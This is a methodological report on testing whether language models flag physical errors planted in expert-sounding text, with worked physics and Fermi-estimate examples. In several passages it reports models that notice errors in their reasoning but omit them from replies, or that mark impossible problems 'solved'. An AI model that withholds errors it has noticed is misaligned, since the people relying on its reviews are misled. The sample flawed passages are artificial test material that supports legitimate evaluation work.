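# Testing whether language models catch physical implausibility in confident expert-sounding text

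## What the test measures and the terms it needs

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write fluent technical prose. Such prose can describe something physically wrong, such as a machine that gives out more energy than it takes in or a radar that detects objects through an aluminium plate, in the same assured tone as the rest of the text. To test whether a model notices, the tester puts one such error into an expert-sounding passage, gives the model the passage with a task, and checks the reply for an objection. This is called a plausibility test.

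The following passage, about a device that stores energy by lifting a weight, contains an error of this kind.

> The module raises a single 12-tonne block 25 m on a guided hoist, storing about 820 kWh. The hoist motor runs as a generator on the way down and returns roughly 85% of that energy to the grid. Because nothing in the module ages chemically, it keeps its rated capacity for decades.

The first sentence overstates the block's stored energy by a factor of 1,000. Lifting a mass m through a height h stores m × g × h of energy, where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.81 m/s². The block therefore stores 12,000 × 9.81 × 25 = 2.94 million joules. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so this is 0.82 kWh, enough to run a 2-kilowatt kettle for about 25 minutes. The error could have come from reading 820 watt-hours as 820 kilowatt-hours.

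### Four abilities behind one reply

A model may fail to flag the block's stated energy for any of four reasons. It may lack knowledge of the formula or the conversion from joules. It may have that knowledge but not check the figure, since the passage already states the energy and a request for a two-sentence summary gives it no reason to do the calculation. It may calculate 0.82 but judge that the mismatch doesn't matter, perhaps because it assumes the module has many blocks that the text doesn't mention. Or it may recognize that the figure is wrong but leave this out of its reply.

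The tester sees only the model's reply. An objection that names the right error is decent evidence that all four abilities worked. A missing objection is much harder to interpret, because a failure of any one ability is enough to cause it, and each failure needs a different remedy. For example, teaching more physics will not help a model that can recall the formula but never applies it.

An example from structural mechanics shows how the failures differ. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) pairs each solvable problem with a version in which one changed fact makes the situation impossible. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The impossible version gives a gauge reading that puts the same end 2.84 mm *down*. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra said it could not solve the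 problem and pointed to the contradiction. The other three replies, all from Anthropic models, marked the problem "solved". Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest, set it aside and solved what remained. Sonnet 5 examined the reading and took it as proof that the end had stayed in contact with the bed. Haiku 4.5 simply used the impossible reading in its answer.

Yang and Wang call these three kinds of miss "noted", "misjudged" and "unexamined". The labels correspond fairly well to not saying (or not saying where it counts), judging wrongly and not checking. They don't show whether the model knew the physics. Haiku 4.5 solved none of the 25 valid problems in the study's harder set, so it may have been unable to tell that the gauge was wrong even with a careful check. A tester needs evidence that the model could have done the check before blaming a miss on a failure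 to check.

A model can miss serious faults even when told to look for them. *PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave models expert-written plans for experiments with body sensors and told them to sort each plan as valid, as having a minor issue (possible, but poor engineering) or as having a fatal violation (the experiment cannot run as described). The best-scoring setup missed 76 fatal violations. Two annotators found that the model had ignored the relevant constraint in 41 of these, and in the other 35 had mentioned the problem but played it down, for instance by calling an unworkable sampling rate "suboptimal". Failures to check and failures of judgment were therefore both common. The annotators could judge only what the model wrote, and a model may do some checking that it never writes down.

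Some models produce written reasoning before the final reply, which can show when a model notices an error but leaves it out of the reply. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two texts for five such models. On average, 46% of the errors that a model had identified in its reasoning were missing from its reply. The models caught between 42% and 51% of the errors in their reasoning, but the range in their replies was wider, from 15% to 40%. Most of the difference between the replies therefore came from how often the models reported what they had noticed, and reading only the replies would exaggerate how much the models differ in noticing errors. I would not apply the 46% to physics, because the test items mix pictures with text, cover nine subjects and often involve missing information, and the models are about a year old.

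People also miss errors that they know enough to catch. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most answer "two", even if they know that it was Noah. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, recount the original experiment, whose participants gave such answers 52.3% of the time although the experimenters had warned them that some questions might be faulty. In their own first experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach included "can't say" among the options, and people still fell for the faulty question almost half the time. In later experiments, paying for correct answers helped only slightly. In the original work, replacing Moses with Nixon removed the illusion. The wrong word has to be close to the right one for people to miss it, and "kilowatt-hour" is close to "watt-hour" in this way.

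### Impossible, infeasible and unlikely

In this report, a statement is physically implausible if it breaks a physical law, exceeds a known limit, contradicts the text's own data or is wrong by a large factor. The block passage meets the last two criteria, since its energy figure contradicts the mass and height it gives and is a thousand times too large.

Psychologists find it useful to distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives the example of baking a cake, which is improbable in an airfryer and impossible in a freezer. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the impossible as whatever violates a known law of nature, and reports that language models above a fairly small size represent this distinction in their internal states. This is mildly encouraging about the first of the four abilities, but the sentences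 were about cakes and freezers, and recognising that a freezer will not bake a cake takes no arithmetic.

Engineering needs a category in between. *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026), a set of claims about materials, defines a claim as feasible if a sufficiently skilled team with appropriate resources could achieve it using current science and technology. A claim can fail that standard without breaking any physical law. If the passage had the block rising 25 *kilometres*, the figure of 820 kWh would be about right, but nobody can yet build the hoist. Because that could change, Costello and colleagues insist that each judgment of feasibility carry a date.

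If the original passage were instead corrected to say that the block rises 25 m and stores 0.82 kWh, it would contain no physical error. Building a 25 m hoist for this purpose would still be a strange and probably rare decision, because about six kilograms of ordinary lithium-ion cells would hold as much energy.

The distinction matters mostly because it affects marking. Anyone can recompute m × g × h, and the result will be the same in ten years, but a verdict of "infeasible" rests on expert opinion. Costello and colleagues record theirs on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, where −2 means that the expert is 95% confident that the claim is infeasible. One claim scored −2 is that an alloy made largely of magnetic metals becomes a superconductor, which the expert called "highly improbable" because the alloy contains so much magnetic material. The expert may well be right, but a model that disagrees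 has not made the same sort of mistake as one that accepts the claim about the block. A tester should not plant statements that are only unlikely as errors. Hu and colleagues cite findings that young children tend to call improbable events impossible, and a model with the same habit would object to every unusual design that works.

### The vocabulary of the test

A planted error is an error that the tester puts into a text on purpose. The passage with 820 kWh is the flawed version, and the otherwise identical passage with 0.82 kWh is the sound version. The answer key records which texts are flawed, where, and why.

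In an unprompted test, the model gets an ordinary task, such as summarising the passage for an investor, with no hint that anything might be wrong. In a direct test, the tester asks whether the text contains an error. This mostly removes the need for the model to think of checking, so the two tests measure different things, and a model that does well on one may not do well on the other.

Flagging means telling the user, in the reply, that something in the text is wrong. A model that silently corrects the figure to 0.82 kWh in its summary has not flagged the error, and Li and colleagues also score silent corrections as misses. Fable 5.1's remark about the gauge counts as a flag under this definition, but Yang and Wang scored it as a miss because software that reads only the status field would treat the problem as solved. Both choices are defensible, but detection figures are not comparable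 between studies that define a flag differently.

Three numbers summarise the results. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of flawed versions that the model flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound versions that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to a real error. If a model tested on 100 pairs flags the planted error in 60 of the flawed versions and wrongly flags 15 of the sound ones, its detection rate is 60%, its false alarm rate is 15%, and its precision is 60 out of 75, or 80%.

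A detection rate means very little without a false alarm rate. In Yang and Wang's study, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of 30 impossible problems but also 14 of 30 valid ones, so its rejections don't show that it could spot the impossible ones. Each time, the only reason it gave was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

Precision depends on how common errors are. Half the texts in the example are flawed, but real documents are presumably flawed less often. If the same model reads 1,000 documents of which 50 are flawed, it will flag 30 of those 50 and about 143 of the 950 sound ones, so its precision drops from 80% to 17%. The model is just as good at telling flawed texts from sound ones, but its user now has to deal with about five false objections for every real one.

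Contamination occurs when a model has been exposed to the test items, their answers or their unaltered originals, either in training or during the test, for example through a web search. A model that has memorized an original can spot the flawed version without reasoning about the physics, so its score may not show how well it detects physical implausibility.

### Who needs the test, and where it comes from

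People need these tests when they use models to review designs, protocols and papers that they cannot check themselves. Liu and colleagues give the example of a plan to sample a muscle signal 500 times a second when the signal contains frequencies of up to 500 Hz. Accurate recording requires a sampling rate of more than twice the highest frequency, so the plan would spoil the data, but a non-specialist would see the low rate as a sensible way to save power.

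There are a fair number of such users. Research Information's *Most peer reviewers now use AI* says that 53% of peer reviewers use AI tools, citing a report by the publisher Frontiers that drew on 1,645 researchers. Much of that use is harmless polishing of prose, but UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?* describes a survey in the physical sciences in which 13% of reviewers said they upload whole manuscripts to chatbots to summarise or digest them. In a survey of engineers covered by R&D World, 199 respondents used AI for calculations or problem solving and 137 for design or concept generation, and the respondents' most common worry was accuracy.

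The test borrows from four lines of research: estimation, physics question answering, false premises, and error detection in papers. A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation from a few known quantities, meant to be right within about a factor of ten. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude, so the block passage is off by three orders of magnitude. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021) proposed Fermi problems as a challenge for AI, and *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) uses a set that records every answer as a power of ten. Physics question sets, up to the research-level problems of *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), test whether a model can reach the right answer when the question is sound. In work on false premises, the question itself is faulty. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues,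 2026) uses the term "know-act gap" for when a model can recognise the fault if asked about it but otherwise answers anyway. Studies of error detection, such as *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), give the model a manuscript with known errors and count how many it reports.

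## Choosing a physical error to plant

The block passage contains a unit error, and a tester could plant at least five other kinds of physical error. The choice affects how hard it is to prove that the flawed version is wrong and how much knowledge a model needs to detect the error. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Kind of error | Example | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched dimensions | The hoist motor must supply a power equal to the block's weight times the height of the lift. | Weight times height is an energy, and power is energy per unit of time. |
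| Slipped unit or prefix | The sensor draws 40 mA from its 3 V cell, a load of 120 W. | 0.04 A × 3 V = 0.12 W. |
| Broken conservation law | The electrolyser splits 9 kg of water into 2 kg of hydrogen and 8 kg of oxygen. | The products weigh 10 kg, which is 1 kg more than the water. |
| Efficiency above the thermodynamic limit | The plant turns 35% of the heat it takes from 120 °C brine into electricity, with cooling water at 25 °C. | The limit for these temperatures is 24%. |
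| Material or device past its limit | The 12-tonne block hangs from a single steel cable 4 mm thick. | The stress is 9.4 GPa, and strong steel wire breaks at about 2 GPa. |
| Measurement that contradicts the mechanism | The foam keeps the heat of the 20 °C room out of the liquid nitrogen, and its outer face stayed at −190 °C throughout. | If the foam insulates, its outer face stays close to room temperature. |

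The efficiency limit is probably the least familiar of these. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T_hot and gives off waste heat at T_cold can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of the heat into work. Both temperatures must be in kelvin, the scale that starts at absolute zero. For this plant the limit is 1 − 298/393, or 24%. The energy still balances at the claimed 35%, since the other 65% leaves as waste heat, so a model that checks only whether the energy adds up will accept the sentence. A tester who leaves the temperatures in Celsius will also accept it, because 1 − 25/120 comes to 79%.

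Some correct statements appear to violate this limit. A heat pump can deliver 4 kW of heat for every 1 kW of electricity because it takes the other 3 kW from the air outside. A tester who plants this "efficiency of 400%" as an impossible claim has therefore not introduced an error. The sentence would be useful in an error-free version of the text, to identify models that flag such claims without checking the physics.

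The strength of a material varies with its grade and treatment, so a planted error should imply a stress far above what the material can bear. A 4 mm cable would need more than four times the strength of good steel wire. Under the same load, the stress in a 9 mm cable would be about 1.9 GPa, and engineers could reasonably disagree about whether it would break.

Readers often need no arithmetic to catch a measurement that contradicts the mechanism. They can compare it with what the mechanism predicts. One example is the beam in Yang and Wang's study whose gauge moved the wrong way. The tester has to rule out other explanations for the reading. If the foam sentence didn't mention the 20 °C room, a cold test chamber could be a plausible explanation.

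### Dimensional analysis, step by step

A dimension is the kind of quantity that a number measures, whatever the unit. Metres, feet and miles all have the dimension of length. In mechanics, mass (M), length (L) and time (T) are enough to build all the other dimensions.

The first step is to write each quantity as a product of powers of mass (M), length (L) and time (T). Speed is length divided by time, or L T⁻¹. Acceleration is speed divided by time, L T⁻². Force is mass times acceleration, M L T⁻². Energy is force times distance, M L² T⁻², and power is energy divided by time, M L² T⁻³.

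The second step is to multiply out each side of the formula, which means adding the exponents. The third is to compare the two sides, one exponent at a time. The sentence about the hoist motor amounts to the formula P = m × g × h:

- The left side is a power, M L² T⁻³.
- The right side is M × L T⁻² × L, which makes M L² T⁻².

Mass and length agree, but time has the exponent −3 on one side and −2 on the other. The formula therefore fails for every block and every height, because switching from seconds to minutes would change the two sides by different factors. Replacing the height h with the hoist's speed v, which has dimensions L T⁻¹, supplies the missing T⁻¹. The resulting formula, P = m × g × v, is correct and gives about 12 kW for a hoist that climbs at 0.1 m/s.

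Quantities can also be added or compared only if they have the same dimension. Problems that involve heat or electricity need further dimensions for temperature and electric current. Software can track units and check dimensions. Pint, a units library for Python, attaches a unit to each number and stops with an error if a program tries to add metres to seconds.

### What dimensional analysis cannot see

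A pure number has no dimension, so a dimensional check can't detect a missing one. The energy of a moving object is ½ × m × v². Without the ½, the formula still has the dimensions of energy and passes. Other checks, such as conservation of energy, can catch the error. If the hoist drops the block from 25 m, the block lands at about 22 m/s, and m × v² gives it 5.9 million joules. It had only 2.94 million joules at the top, so the result violates conservation of energy.

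The check also misses a swap between two units of the same dimension. Pounds and tons both measure mass, so a "12-pound block" has the same exponents as a 12-ton one. The 820 kWh in the original passage gets through for the same reason. Such errors show only in the size of the number, which is usually tested with a Fermi estimate. Some swaps are too small to count as physical errors. A US ton is 907 kg, so writing "ton" for "tonne" changes the mass by less than a tenth.

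Finally, different quantities can share a dimension. Torque, the turning effect of a force, has the dimensions of force times distance, and so does energy. A passage that equates the torque on the hoist's drum with the energy stored in the block will therefore pass a dimensional check.

### How well models handle dimensions

Recent models, even small ones, assign dimensions reliably when the task calls for it. In *AI Buckingham*, Cheng, Zhang and He (2026) describe a system that searches data for scaling laws. In its first step, a language model reads a description of a physical problem and lists the quantities involved with their dimensions. They compared three models at this step on ten problems, including pipe flow, heat convection and the melting of metal by a laser. Each problem had an original wording and a rephrased one, which replaced the name of one quantity with a description or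 a defining relation. They ran each model ten times on each wording, for a total of 600 trials.

A trial succeeded only if the model got every quantity and exponent right and the result passed a review, in which GPT-5 mini compared the dimensions with reference entries. The reviewer could send the work back once. The figures are successes per 100 trials.

| Model | First attempt, original | First attempt, rephrased | After revision, original | After revision, rephrased |
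|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79 | 85 | 97 | 97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40 | 33 | 88 | 90 |

Rephrasing made little difference overall, but the choice of problem mattered a great deal. On the original wordings, 19 of GPT-4.1 mini's 21 failures came from two problems, a generator driven by a conducting fluid in a magnetic field and the flow of air along a surface. The air-flow problem included an integral of squared speed with respect to distance, whose dimensions are L³ T⁻². Both older models made errors on it, either leaving out the length that the integration adds or including a mass that doesn't belong. In the laser problem, GPT-4o mini gave a temperature difference the dimension of time. Even GPT-5 mini sometimes made mistakes in the generator problem, taking η to be magnetic diffusivity when it was electrical resistivity. Six failures don't count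 against the models, because all the initial dimensions were right and the fault was in the review.

A tester who wants a dimension error to be hard to spot should therefore put it in an electrical, thermal or integrated quantity rather than in a speed or a force. But the models in these trials were told to write out the dimensions, so the results show what the models know, not whether they would run the same check on a formula in a passage they were only asked to summarise.

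If the best current models miss a planted error, lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason. GPT-5 mini is a small model from August 2025, while *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for frontier models on well-defined, textbook-style problems. As recently as 2023, *Enhancing Quantitative Reasoning Skills of Large Language Models through Dimension Perception* treated dimensions as something models still had to learn. It introduced seven tasks on quantities, dimensions and scales, and used extra training to fill the gaps.

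Models also rarely make dimension errors in their own work. *CMPhysBench* (2025) sorted the mistakes that 17 models made on problems in condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. Each model made 0 to 6 unit or dimension errors and 123 to 325 errors in which it misused a concept or a physical model. These models are now old, but the proportions matter for testing how well a model reviews another model's text. A test made up only of unit errors would miss most of the mistakes in such text.

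### How well models handle units

Most models convert units well, but some can make many errors. Atta-Duncan (2026) wrote 3,600 short problems for *Same Quantity, Different Answer* and restated many of them with the same quantities in a different form. In the unit-conversion set, for example, 2 m became 200 cm while the question still asked for an answer in metres. Four of the five open-weight models lost less than three percentage points of accuracy on 1,000 converted problems. Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% to 69.9%, and 265 of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten.

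These are the same kind of error as the one in the block passage, except that the model makes them itself. If a model with this weakness said nothing about the 820 kWh, the tester could not conclude that it had failed to check, because it might have checked and converted the joules wrongly. Atta-Duncan ran Mistral Small 4 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the model may do better in normal use.

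The size of the error matters too. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven small open-weight models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy was high when the two quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close. The models apparently weigh two separate clues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, instead of converting both quantities to a common unit. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the direction of these two clues explained 76% of the variation in one model's preferences, while the true ratio of the lengths explained 2%, partly because the ratio hardly varies among such close pairs. The models tended to do worse on pairs that mixed metric and imperial units.

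An error of a factor of 1,000 is well outside the range where these models confuse magnitudes. Substituting pounds for kilograms gives an error of a factor of 2.2, which is much closer to that range, so a model that misses it might only be comparing the magnitudes poorly.

Planting an error in a rare unit will lower the detection rate for reasons that have little to do with plausibility. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) tested three open-weight models on questions about food prices by weight. Their accuracy dropped by 11 to 31 percentage points when the weights were in Korean *geun* or Chinese *jin* instead of kilograms, even though the questions were in Korean or Chinese.

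*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) has the experiment closest to a planted unit error. It put wrong unit conversions into a chain of reasoning and had models continue from there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected. GPT-4o mini accepted a wrong intermediate value, converted it further and gave 9,600 seconds as its final answer. This is encouraging about the stronger models, but a model can reach the right final answer by correcting the error silently, which would count as a miss in a plausibility test. Many of the questions also didn't specify the unit of the answer, so the paper advises caution about these results.

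An irrelevant number in the passage can also affect the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) asked a Qwen model for the force that keeps a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s around a circle of radius 1 m. The correct answer is 18 N. The question also mentioned the temperature of the track wall, which doesn't affect the force. When that temperature was 18 °C, the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer shifted by a factor of about ten. This is a single example, and the model answered 6 N at every temperature. Still, a tester can easily make sure that the correct value, 0.82 in the block passage, doesn't appear elsewhere in the flawed version.

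Differences in notation or units can also cause marking errors. Atta-Duncan's first marking program could not read scientific notation written with a multiplication sign, such as 8.23 × 10³, so it rejected many correct answers. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) gives the example of a grader that fails to match 600 nm with 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m. It applies fixed rules first, then uses a language model to recheck answers the rules reject. Objections need the same care in marking. An objection that the block stores 2.94 MJ, not 820 kWh, should count as finding the error even if the answer key gives 0.82 kWh.

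### Explicit errors and unstated facts

The masses in the table's electrolyser sentence don't add up, since 2 kg and 8 kg make 10 kg, not 9 kg. If the tester changes the 8 to a 7, they do add up, but the sentence is still wrong because 9 kg of ordinary water contains only 1 kg of hydrogen. To notice this, a reader has to know that hydrogen makes up only a ninth of water's mass, which the text doesn't say.

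The version that can be disproved by addition is easy to certify, because anyone can check the sum, but it is also easy to catch. Every strong model may get full marks on a direct test made up of such errors, in which case the test would reveal no difference between them. Explicit errors are more useful in an unprompted test, where the tester can be fairly sure that the model knows enough to catch them, so a miss points to a failure to check, judge or speak up.

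Errors that depend on an unstated fact are closer to what users need help with. One example from *PHYSDOX* is a plan to sample a muscle signal too slowly, which gives the signal and sampling frequencies but not the rule that connects them. Such errors are harder for a model to catch because it has to supply the missing fact before it can detect the conflict.

The line between the two sorts of error depends on the reader. *MOLERR2FIX* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) collected descriptions of molecules written by language models, and chemists marked 1,193 errors in them. Each description came with the molecule's structure in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters, so a chemist could check many of the errors against data on the page. The best model, Grok-3, named 77% of the kinds of error present, and 59% of the kinds it named were right. When the models saw the faulty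 passage and had to explain what was wrong, the best, o4-mini, matched the experts' explanation 43% of the time. Newer models would presumably do better, but the example shows that an error can contradict the text's own data and still take specialist knowledge to find.

Unstated facts also make the tester's job harder, because the answer key depends on them and they can have exceptions. Heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary one, is about a fifth hydrogen by mass. Splitting 9 kg of it gives 1.8 kg of hydrogen and 7.2 kg of oxygen, which round to the 2 and 7 in the supposedly impossible sentence, so a model could justify accepting it. The tester can rule out heavy water by writing "tap water".

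A sensible test includes both kinds of error and reports their detection rates separately. The tester can also ask the model about each unstated fact in a separate conversation, for instance what share of water's mass is hydrogen. If the model answers "about a ninth" but doesn't flag the 2 kg of hydrogen, missing knowledge doesn't explain the failure, and the tester can look for another cause.

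## Checking magnitudes with Fermi estimates

Some unstated facts are numbers that most readers know only roughly, such as the amount of copper in a data centre. A passage can get such a number wrong by a factor of a thousand even if its units and dimensions are correct. To notice the error, a reader needs a rough idea of the correct value, which a Fermi estimate can provide. The chip maker NVIDIA once accidentally published an error of this kind.

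### Half a million tons of copper

The computers in a data centre sit in racks, tall cabinets that often get power at 54 volts through thick copper bars called busbars. In May 2025 NVIDIA proposed a switch to 800 volts, which needs less copper because the same power takes less current. AIwire's *NVIDIA 800 V HVDC Architecture Will Power the Next Generation of AI* (2025) is a copy, dated 30 May, of the original text. In it, five NVIDIA authors wrote that a 1-megawatt rack at 54 volts requires up to 200 kg of busbar and, in the next sentence, that the rack busbars of a 1-gigawatt data centre could require "up to half a million tons of copper".

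A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, so 200 kg per megawatt comes to 200,000 kg, or 200 tonnes. Half a million tonnes is 2,500 times as much. (If the authors meant US tons, the factor is about 2,300.)

The figure was probably meant to be in pounds. In the comment thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one reader did the multiplication and asked where the figure came from, and another replied that it should have been half a million pounds. That is 227 tonnes, which is plausible. Hackaday's *Size (and Units) Really Do Matter* explains that 200 tonnes is about 440,000 pounds, which somebody rounded up to half a million, and that the unit was then changed from pounds to tons.

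Other writers repeated both the figure and the contradiction. TechPowerUp gave about 200 kg of copper per rack and incorrectly said that for a 1 GW installation this "adds up to nearly half a million metric tons". *Шизопроводность* (birdwatcher, 2026), a blog post, quotes an article on the error from the financial news site investingLive, which said that Forbes had recently picked up the figure, that it had spread further through analysts' research notes and AI training sets, and that it was still on NVIDIA's website. The article's address, as listed by frontpage, dates it to 13 January 2026, more than seven months after the figure was published. A commenter on that listing soon reported that NVIDIA had corrected the page.

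NVIDIA's page now gives "up to 200,000 kg". Its only update note, dated 31 July, is about new partners and branding. The figure is still followed by the conclusion that the current technology clearly isn't sustainable at this scale, although the copper figure is now 2,500 times smaller.

A reader could have caught the error in several ways.

| Check | What the reader has to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
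| Multiply 200 kg per megawatt by 1,000 | A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. | 200 tonnes, so the text contradicts itself. |
| Divide half a million tonnes among 1,000 racks | The density of copper and the size of a rack | 500 tonnes per rack, enough solid copper to fill about 35 racks |
| Compare half a million tonnes with world copper demand | The world uses about 28 million tonnes a year. | One data centre would take 1.8% of a year's demand. |
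| Do the same for 30 gigawatts of data centres | World demand, and how much capacity companies plan to build | 15 million tonnes, more than half of a year's demand |

The multiplication shows that the two figures contradict each other, but not which one is wrong. Dividing the copper among the racks shows that the larger figure is wrong, since a rack can't hold 35 times its own volume in copper. NVIDIA also mentions 200-kg busbars for a single rack in a separate text, which supports the smaller figure.

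The comparison with world demand takes more effort and proves less. A reader has to know or look up the total, which S&P Global (2026) puts at 28.3 million metric tons for 2025, and then decide whether 1.8% is too much for one data centre. Hackaday wrote that such a share could be true but looked suspicious. The result becomes absurd only if the reader multiplies it by the 30 gigawatts that the industry might plausibly build, as investingLive did, and that requires another outside number.

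A tester can therefore make two quite different items from one error, either by keeping the 200 kg figure, so that the model needs only one multiplication, or by deleting the sentence that gives it, so that the model has to estimate the copper itself. The NVIDIA text is no longer a good item in either form, because a model's training data may include discussion of the mistake.

### How a Fermi estimate works

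A Fermi estimate splits an unknown quantity into factors that are easier to guess, then combines them. Suppose that the text had given only the gigawatt figure. A reader who knows some electrical engineering could estimate the copper in one rack like this:

1. A megawatt at 54 volts is a current of 1,000,000 / 54, or about 18,500 amperes.
2. A copper bar can carry roughly 2 amperes per square millimetre without overheating, so it needs a cross-section of about 9,300 mm².
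3. The bar runs the height of the rack, about 2 m, and the current needs a second bar to return through. The two bars have a volume of about 0.037 m³.
4. Copper weighs about 8,960 kg per cubic metre, so the bars weigh about 330 kg.

A thousand such racks would hold 330 tonnes of copper. This is 1.7 times NVIDIA's current figure, which is close for a Fermi estimate. Even by this estimate, the printed figure of half a million is 1,500 times too large.

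The least certain factor is the 2 amperes per square millimetre, which depends on the cooling and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Because the factors multiply, their errors do too, so it is easier to add the errors as logarithms. On the log10 scale, an error of a factor of ten counts as 1 and a factor of two as about 0.3. If an estimate has three uncertain factors, each typically off by 0.3, and their errors are independent, the typical error of the product is √(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.5, which is a factor of about three. This is less than the sum of the three errors, 0.9 or a factor of eight, because some of them usually cancel.

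Some Fermi estimates need no physics. For example, *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* includes a question about how much water a school uses each week. The reference solution is 7 days × 18 litres per student per day × 516 students = 65,016 litres. The false precision is harmless because only the power of ten matters much.

### Scoring an estimate

The same paper took its scoring rule from the Science Olympiad, a competition in which an answer of the right order of magnitude earns full points and each further order of magnitude costs a third of them. Its version is continuous. If A is the reference answer and A′ is the model's answer, then

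score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ × |log10(A′/A)|).

A perfect answer scores 1, a tenfold error scores 0.67 and a hundredfold error scores 0.33. An error of a factor of 1,000 or more in either direction scores 0. Against a reference of 200 kg, the busbar estimate of 330 kg would score 0.93 and the figure of half a million tons would score 0.

An average score of 0.5 can come from a model that is always off by a factor of about 30, or from one that gives perfect answers to half the questions and useless answers to the rest. The second model would be much better at catching errors on the questions it can answer.

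The rule also gives credit for a right answer reached through nonsensical reasoning. To estimate how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, one model in the 2021 paper multiplied 10,000 airborne people by "10 stations in Europe". Its answer of 100,000 scored 0.98 because it was close to the reference answer of 85,090. A tester who wants to know whether a model can estimate should read some of its working.

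### How well models estimate

The 2021 paper introduced two sets of problems. One has 928 real questions from websites, quizzes and olympiads, each with supporting facts and a worked solution that a computer can run. The other has 10,000 questions generated from 12 templates, such as how many of one object fit into another. The paper tested Google's T5, a language model, which was off by about two orders of magnitude on the real questions even after extra training. When T5 had to answer directly from the question alone, it scored 0.21, slightly lower than the 0.22 for answering "1000" to every question. These results are now only of historical interest, but later studies still use the real questions.

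*LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on 556 Fermi questions. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.50, and the best came from GPT-4 with the most detailed instructions. GPT-3.5 also sorted the questions into clear ones, such as what fraction of the sun's output reaches the Earth, and ones that were ambiguous or needed unusual information. All three models did better on the clear questions, by 0.04 to 0.15 points. A vague quantity is also a poor choice for a planted error, because the model could reasonably interpret it differently.

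In the largest study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 of the real questions from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 22% to 53% of the answers were within a factor of 10 of the reference, and 30% to 63% were off by more than a factor of 100. The best model was gpt-oss-20b, which was far from the largest.

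Every model also pulled its estimates towards the middle. All 15 overestimated quantities below about a million and underestimated those above about a billion.

Arithmetic does not seem to have been the main difficulty. In one experiment with five of the models, Fortuna and Bertalanič had each model list its factors and let a program multiply them. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The models had apparently chosen bad factors, and multiplying several exactly produced larger errors than a single guess did.

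There are good reasons to expect a current frontier model to do better. Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off extended reasoning, limited reply length, and in the main runs asked for the final number before the explanation, so many of the answers were probably closer to guesses than to worked estimates. Some of the reference answers were also wrong or rested on badly posed questions. An audit flagged 29 questions on which the models agreed with one another but not with the answer key. Four of these had independently checkable values, and the models were right on all four. Neither this study nor the 2025 one covers the frontier models of 2026, and I would not use their accuracy figures to predict how those models will do.

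### How large a planted error must be

Most correct figures will differ somewhat from a reader's rough estimate, so the reader has to allow a margin. The estimate can expose a planted error only if the error puts the figure outside that margin. We can use a simple model to calculate how large the error must be.

Let s be the typical size, or standard deviation, of the reader's estimation error on the log10 scale, and suppose that these errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The reader flags a figure if it differs from the estimate by more than t orders of magnitude. The tester has multiplied the true value by 10 to the power d, so d is 0 in the sound version, 1 for a tenfold error and 2 for a hundredfold one. The gap between the printed figure and the estimate is then normal too, with mean d and standard deviation s. The probability of a flag is the chance that this gap is above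 t or below −t:

P(flag) = Φ((d − t)/s) + Φ((−d − t)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

With s = 0.5, as in the estimate with three uncertain factors, and t = 1, both terms are Φ(−2), or 2.3%, for a sound figure, so the reader wrongly flags about 5% of sound figures. A tenfold error puts the average gap at the threshold, so the reader misses half of these errors. For a hundredfold error, the main term is Φ(2), so the reader catches about 98%. The table also shows a less accurate estimator, with s = 1, first at the same threshold and then at a wider one.

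| Size of the planted error | s = 0.5, flags gaps above 10× | s = 1, flags gaps above 10× | s = 1, flags gaps above 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sound version) | 5% | 32% | 5% |
| 2× | 9% | 34% | 6% |
| 10× | 50% | 52% | 16% |
| 100× | 98% | 84% | 50% |
| 1,000× | over 99.9% | 98% | 84% |

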